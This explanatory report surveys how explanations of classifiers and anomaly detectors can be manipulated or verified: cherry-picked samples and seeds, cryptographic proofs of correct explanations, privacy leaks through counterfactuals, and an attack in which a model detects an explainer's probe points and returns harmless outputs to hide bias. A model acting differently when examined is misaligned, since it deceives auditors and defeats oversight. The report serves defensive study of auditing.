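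Two tests check for fraud by comparing the sample's outputs with those of the whole group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two distributions, and the Wald test looks for a shift in the average. Laberge and colleagues found that the tests raised false alarms on 3.8% to 5.0% of honest samples, within the permitted 5%. They then ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 people, and the tests consistently failed to detect the fraud. The median attack cut the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on data about reoffending and bank marketing, and by about half on the Adult data and data about crime in US communities.

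The uv example shows why. Every background case has an output of 0, so the outputs of a biased sample look exactly like those of an unbiased one. The problem would probably be worse for an anomaly detector, whose background would consist of normal cases with similarly low scores. Comparing the features themselves would reveal that nine cases in ten lie at (0, 4). In the audit scenario, however, the company can argue that privacy justifies withholding the data needed for this comparison.

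The attack hides only one feature at a time, and it applies only to the common version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features. The simplest defence is to let the auditor draw the sample. If the company can't release the whole dataset, it can number the records and let the auditor pick the numbers at random.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Since selection is hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. The provider should publish its methods, settings and random seeds, and state its computing budget as a number of model evaluations instead of a time limit, because the amount of computation a time limit allows depends on the hardware. If the explanation compares the anomaly with normal cases, the provider should also publish the version of the reference pool, the distance formula, the scaling of each feature and the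 rule for ties.

A provider can run the method correctly and still get a convenient explanation by trying different random seeds. If one seed in ten gives such an explanation, a provider who tries 22 seeds has a 90% chance of finding one. Publishing the successful seed afterwards makes the explanation reproducible but doesn't reveal the other 21 attempts. Hinns and colleagues therefore suggest declaring seeds in advance or combining results over several seeds. Searching for the nearest stored case needs no seed, which is a good argument for using it.

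A fixed rule stops the provider from choosing anew for each alarm, but the provider can still test several rules on last year's alarms and adopt the most convenient one. For this reason, Hinns and colleagues want regulators and industries to agree on common rules. Until such rules exist, an auditor can explain the same alarms using two or three standard distances and look at those where the diagnosis changes, such as the account at (8, 1).

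### Proving that the provider followed the procedure

A published rule is of little use if nobody can check that the provider follows it, and companies often keep their models and data secret. Two cryptographic tools can help. With a commitment, the provider publishes a short string that reveals nothing about the model or data but matches only that model or data, so the provider can't swap them later. The provider can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show others that a calculation on the committed model or data was correct, without revealing either.

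Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine the two for LIME, which fits its linear model to the predictions for points sampled around the case. It works as follows:

1. Before any customer asks for an explanation, the owner publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the owner either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them as well.
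2. The customer sends a case and a random number of their own.
3. The owner adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the key of a hash function, which generates the sample points. Neither side can steer the result.
4. The owner runs the model on the sample points and proves that each prediction comes from the committed weights.
5. If LIME gives nearby points more weight, the proof checks these weights against a table of precomputed values, because proof systems can't handle exponential functions directly.
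6. The owner fits the linear model and proves that the fit is nearly optimal.
7. The customer receives the prediction, the explanation and the proof, and checks the proof.

Repeating the whole optimisation inside the proof would take too long, so in step 6 the owner supplies a solution to a related problem, the dual. This solution gives a lower bound on the error of any fit. If the error of the owner's fit is within ε of this bound, it is also within ε of the lowest possible error.

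Step 3 could protect any counterfactual search that involves chance, as well as LIME, because a provider who has to mix in the customer's number can't try 22 seeds and keep the best result.

Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The largest proof was about 13 kilobytes. These times and sizes are practical for a loan decision or a serious alarm, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, the data had at most 23 features, and LIME used 300 sample points. Rounding the networks' weights for the proof system also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Image detectors such as PatchCore use far larger networks, so their proofs would take much longer.

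Proving a BorderLIME explanation comes close to proving a counterfactual, because BorderLIME first looks for a nearby point in another class and then runs LIME around that point. To find the point, it takes equal steps from the original case in several random directions until the class changes, and it keeps the closest point found. Yadav and colleagues needed 4.85 minutes to prove a BorderLIME explanation, compared with 1.17 minutes for the matching version of ordinary LIME, and the proof was 18.3 kilobytes rather than 10.4.

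The proof shows that the search ran correctly, but not that no closer point exists. From the account at (8, 1), only about 21% of all directions lead into the normal region around the original three cases, so a search along five random directions would miss that region in about 30% of runs. With more features, random directions usually miss more often.

A search in December 2026 found no zero-knowledge proof designed for counterfactual explanations. Proving that a counterfactual gets a normal verdict should be easy, since it takes only one proved prediction. It is much harder to prove that no closer counterfactual exists, for the same reason that it is hard to prove that a provider did not cherry-pick.

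### Proofs for nearest-neighbour search

A nearest stored case is easier to verify, and researchers have already built proofs of correct retrieval for search engines and for language models that look up documents. In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to each version of a database. When a user challenges a result, the operator proves that the items returned are exactly those that the published search procedure finds in that version, without revealing anything else about the database. *Atlas* (2026) does this for HNSW, a popular search method that moves through a network of linked items towards the query. Its proof covers the items visited and the distance comparisons. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

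These systems weren't built for explanations, but they should transfer fairly directly, with two caveats, because the reference pool serves as the database and the flagged case as the query.

These search methods are approximate, so even a correct run can miss the nearest case. With HNSW, the provider also builds the links between items. A provider who left out the links to an inconvenient reference could validly prove that the search never reached it. For a pool of a few thousand cases, proving an exact comparison with every case would be safer. *Atlas* avoids a full scan because of the computation it requires, but that matters mostly for very large collections.

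If the provider commits to a new version of the pool every day, it could also choose the version that gives the best explanation. The rule therefore has to specify which version to use, for example the last one published before the alarm.

Proofs on demand also save computing time, because the provider produces them only when challenged. If an auditor challenges 5% of alarms at random, a provider who breaks the rule for 45 alarms has a 90% chance of being caught. A provider who breaks it for a single important alarm has a 95% chance of going undetected, so the analyst handling a serious alarm should also be able to demand a proof.

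### What a correct proof leaves open

None of these proofs shows that the pool is free of tampering or that the rule is a good one. If a supplier has planted the false case (7.5, −3), the provider can validly prove that it is the nearest stored case to (8, 1), but the contrast (0.5, 4) is still misleading. The provider could also give valid proofs after committing to NICE's distance because it favours (8, −6), or after committing to a pool from which it had deleted inconvenient normal cases.

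Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for models. An owner can train a model to give innocent explanations for biased decisions and then commit to that model. Even a cryptographic proof of honest training would not establish where the training data came from.

Commitments still prevent the provider from using one model for verdicts and another for explanations, and from changing the pool after an alarm. If a stored case later turns out to be false, the commitment also shows which version contained it, and so which explanations it could have affected.

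### Looking for models that behave differently under explanation

An auditor who can only query a model can look for signs that it detects an explanation method and changes its output in response. Slack and colleagues published an attack that works this way in 2020, a year before their attack on counterfactuals. It exploits the many unrealistic sample points that LIME and SHAP send to the model. The attacker trains a second model to detect these points and returns harmless predictions for them, while real people still get biased ones.

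Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, detect this attack with a method called KNN-CAD. The auditor collects realistic cases and records the model's prediction for each. For a new query, the auditor finds its k nearest neighbours among these cases and computes

d_other / (d_other + d_same),

where d_same is a typical distance to the neighbours with the same prediction as the query and d_other is a typical distance to those with a different one. If the distances are 4 and 1, the score is 0.2, which means that the model's answer doesn't fit the neighbourhood. The auditor scores a set of real cases and a set of the explanation method's sample points, and measures the gap between the two distributions of scores. A large gap suggests that the model treats the sample points differently.

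They tested this on three datasets, with five attacks for each explanation method:

| Explanation method | Gap for honest models | Gap for attacked models |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

A suitable threshold separates all the attacked models from the honest ones. The margin is comfortable for SHAP, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. An auditor would have to choose it without knowing which models are honest, so the perfect separation for LIME is weak evidence. Carmichael and Scheirer could also remove the suspicious sample points before computing the explanation. On the reoffending data, this returned race, which the attack had hidden, to the most important features.

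The method needs relatively little data, and its scores hardly got worse with only 10% of the training cases. It doesn't cover a model that falsifies its outputs only occasionally. It also can't detect cherry-picking or a biased background, because in both cases the model returns its real output for every query.

KNN-CAD would need changes before it could audit an anomaly detector. If the auditor's realistic cases are all normal, a flagged query has no neighbour with the same verdict. KNN-CAD then treats d_same as infinite, so the score is 0, the most suspicious value, even for an honest detector. To avoid this, the auditor would have to add known anomalies of the kind under investigation. The nearest-stored-case method is less open to this sort of attack because choosing the reference from a fixed pool requires no queries to the detector.

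### What openness reveals about the data

Outsiders could check a provider if it published the pool and the rule, but the pool may contain records of patients, customers or employees. An explanation that shows a stored case already reveals one of those records. Counterfactuals can leak information less directly through membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

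The attack in *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) needs only one explanation for each person investigated. Training often moves a model's boundary away from the cases it has seen, so their counterfactuals tend to be farther away. The attacker measures the distance to the counterfactual and compares it with a threshold. Setting the threshold takes only about 30 cases for which the attacker knows whether they were in the training data. The table shows how often the attack was right on four datasets when the explained model was a neural network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

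| Data | Features | NICE | Wachter's method | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 600 | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Location | 446 | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Texas-100 | 6,170 | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult | 14 | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the case until the model assigns one a different class. The attack failed on the Adult data, where the model performed equally well on training data and new data, so the leak depends heavily on how closely a model fits its training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations and found similar variation. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe.

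This attack is meant to reveal whether the explained case was in the training data. It is probably less of a concern for anomaly explanations, because a flagged case usually wasn't in that data if the detector learned only from normal cases. The people at risk are those whose records are in the reference pool.

*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to the model and sees only counterfactuals given to other people, plus some similar data for comparison. A record that lies unusually close to many of these counterfactuals was probably in the training data. The attacker combines several ways of measuring this closeness.

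With NICE's counterfactuals, the attack reached an AUROC of 0.615 on a dataset about reoffending and between 0.511 and 0.515 on three others (guessing gives 0.5). Even on the reoffending data, it identified only 1.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, so an attacker could hardly ever name anyone with confidence. Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals leak the most, but their highest AUROC, 0.694, came from an optimised method that doesn't use stored cases.

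They also counted how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly. On the reoffending data, NICE's counterfactuals matched an average of three records each. These data have only eight features, so many people share the same values and a match doesn't identify one of them. On home-credit data with 23 features, NICE produced almost no exact matches, because it usually copies only some of a stored case's values. A method that returned whole stored cases averaged 0.81 matches per counterfactual on the same data. With that many features, a match is much more likely to identify one person.

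Openness also helps the attackers described earlier, because a published pool shows intruders and data suppliers exactly where the stored cases lie.

### Reconciling checks with privacy

Differential privacy, the usual formal protection, adds randomness so that including or leaving out any one record barely changes the probability of any output. Oksuz and colleagues point out that training a model with differential privacy doesn't protect separate reference data that the explanation method uses. A rule that shows the nearest stored case can't satisfy differential privacy, since removing (2.2, 1.3) from the pool changes what the analyst sees. A noisy reference could satisfy it, but the provider could then choose among random seeds again, unless the customer contributed to the randomness as in ExpProof.

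Limiting the number of queries does little against Babaei and colleagues' attacker, who never queries the model. Access controls are more useful. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanations as sensitive data and limiting who can read them and how long a company keeps them. Zero-knowledge proofs also help because they let outsiders check the choice of reference without seeing the rest of the pool. But whoever receives the explanation still sees the reference, and over many alarms can collect a partial copy of the pool.

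For most companies, it is sensible to give different people different amounts of detail. An auditor bound by confidentiality can inspect the full pool and where its cases came from. A security analyst can see the reference, its age and its source. An outsider may need only the rounded contrast. For the account at (8, 1), each of the original three stored cases gives a contrast of (6, 0) when rounded to whole units, so an outsider learns that traffic triggered the alarm but not which stored case was the reference. Rounding doesn't formally guarantee that the stored cases stay hidden, and someone who could submit many slightly different cases could still work out roughly where they lie.
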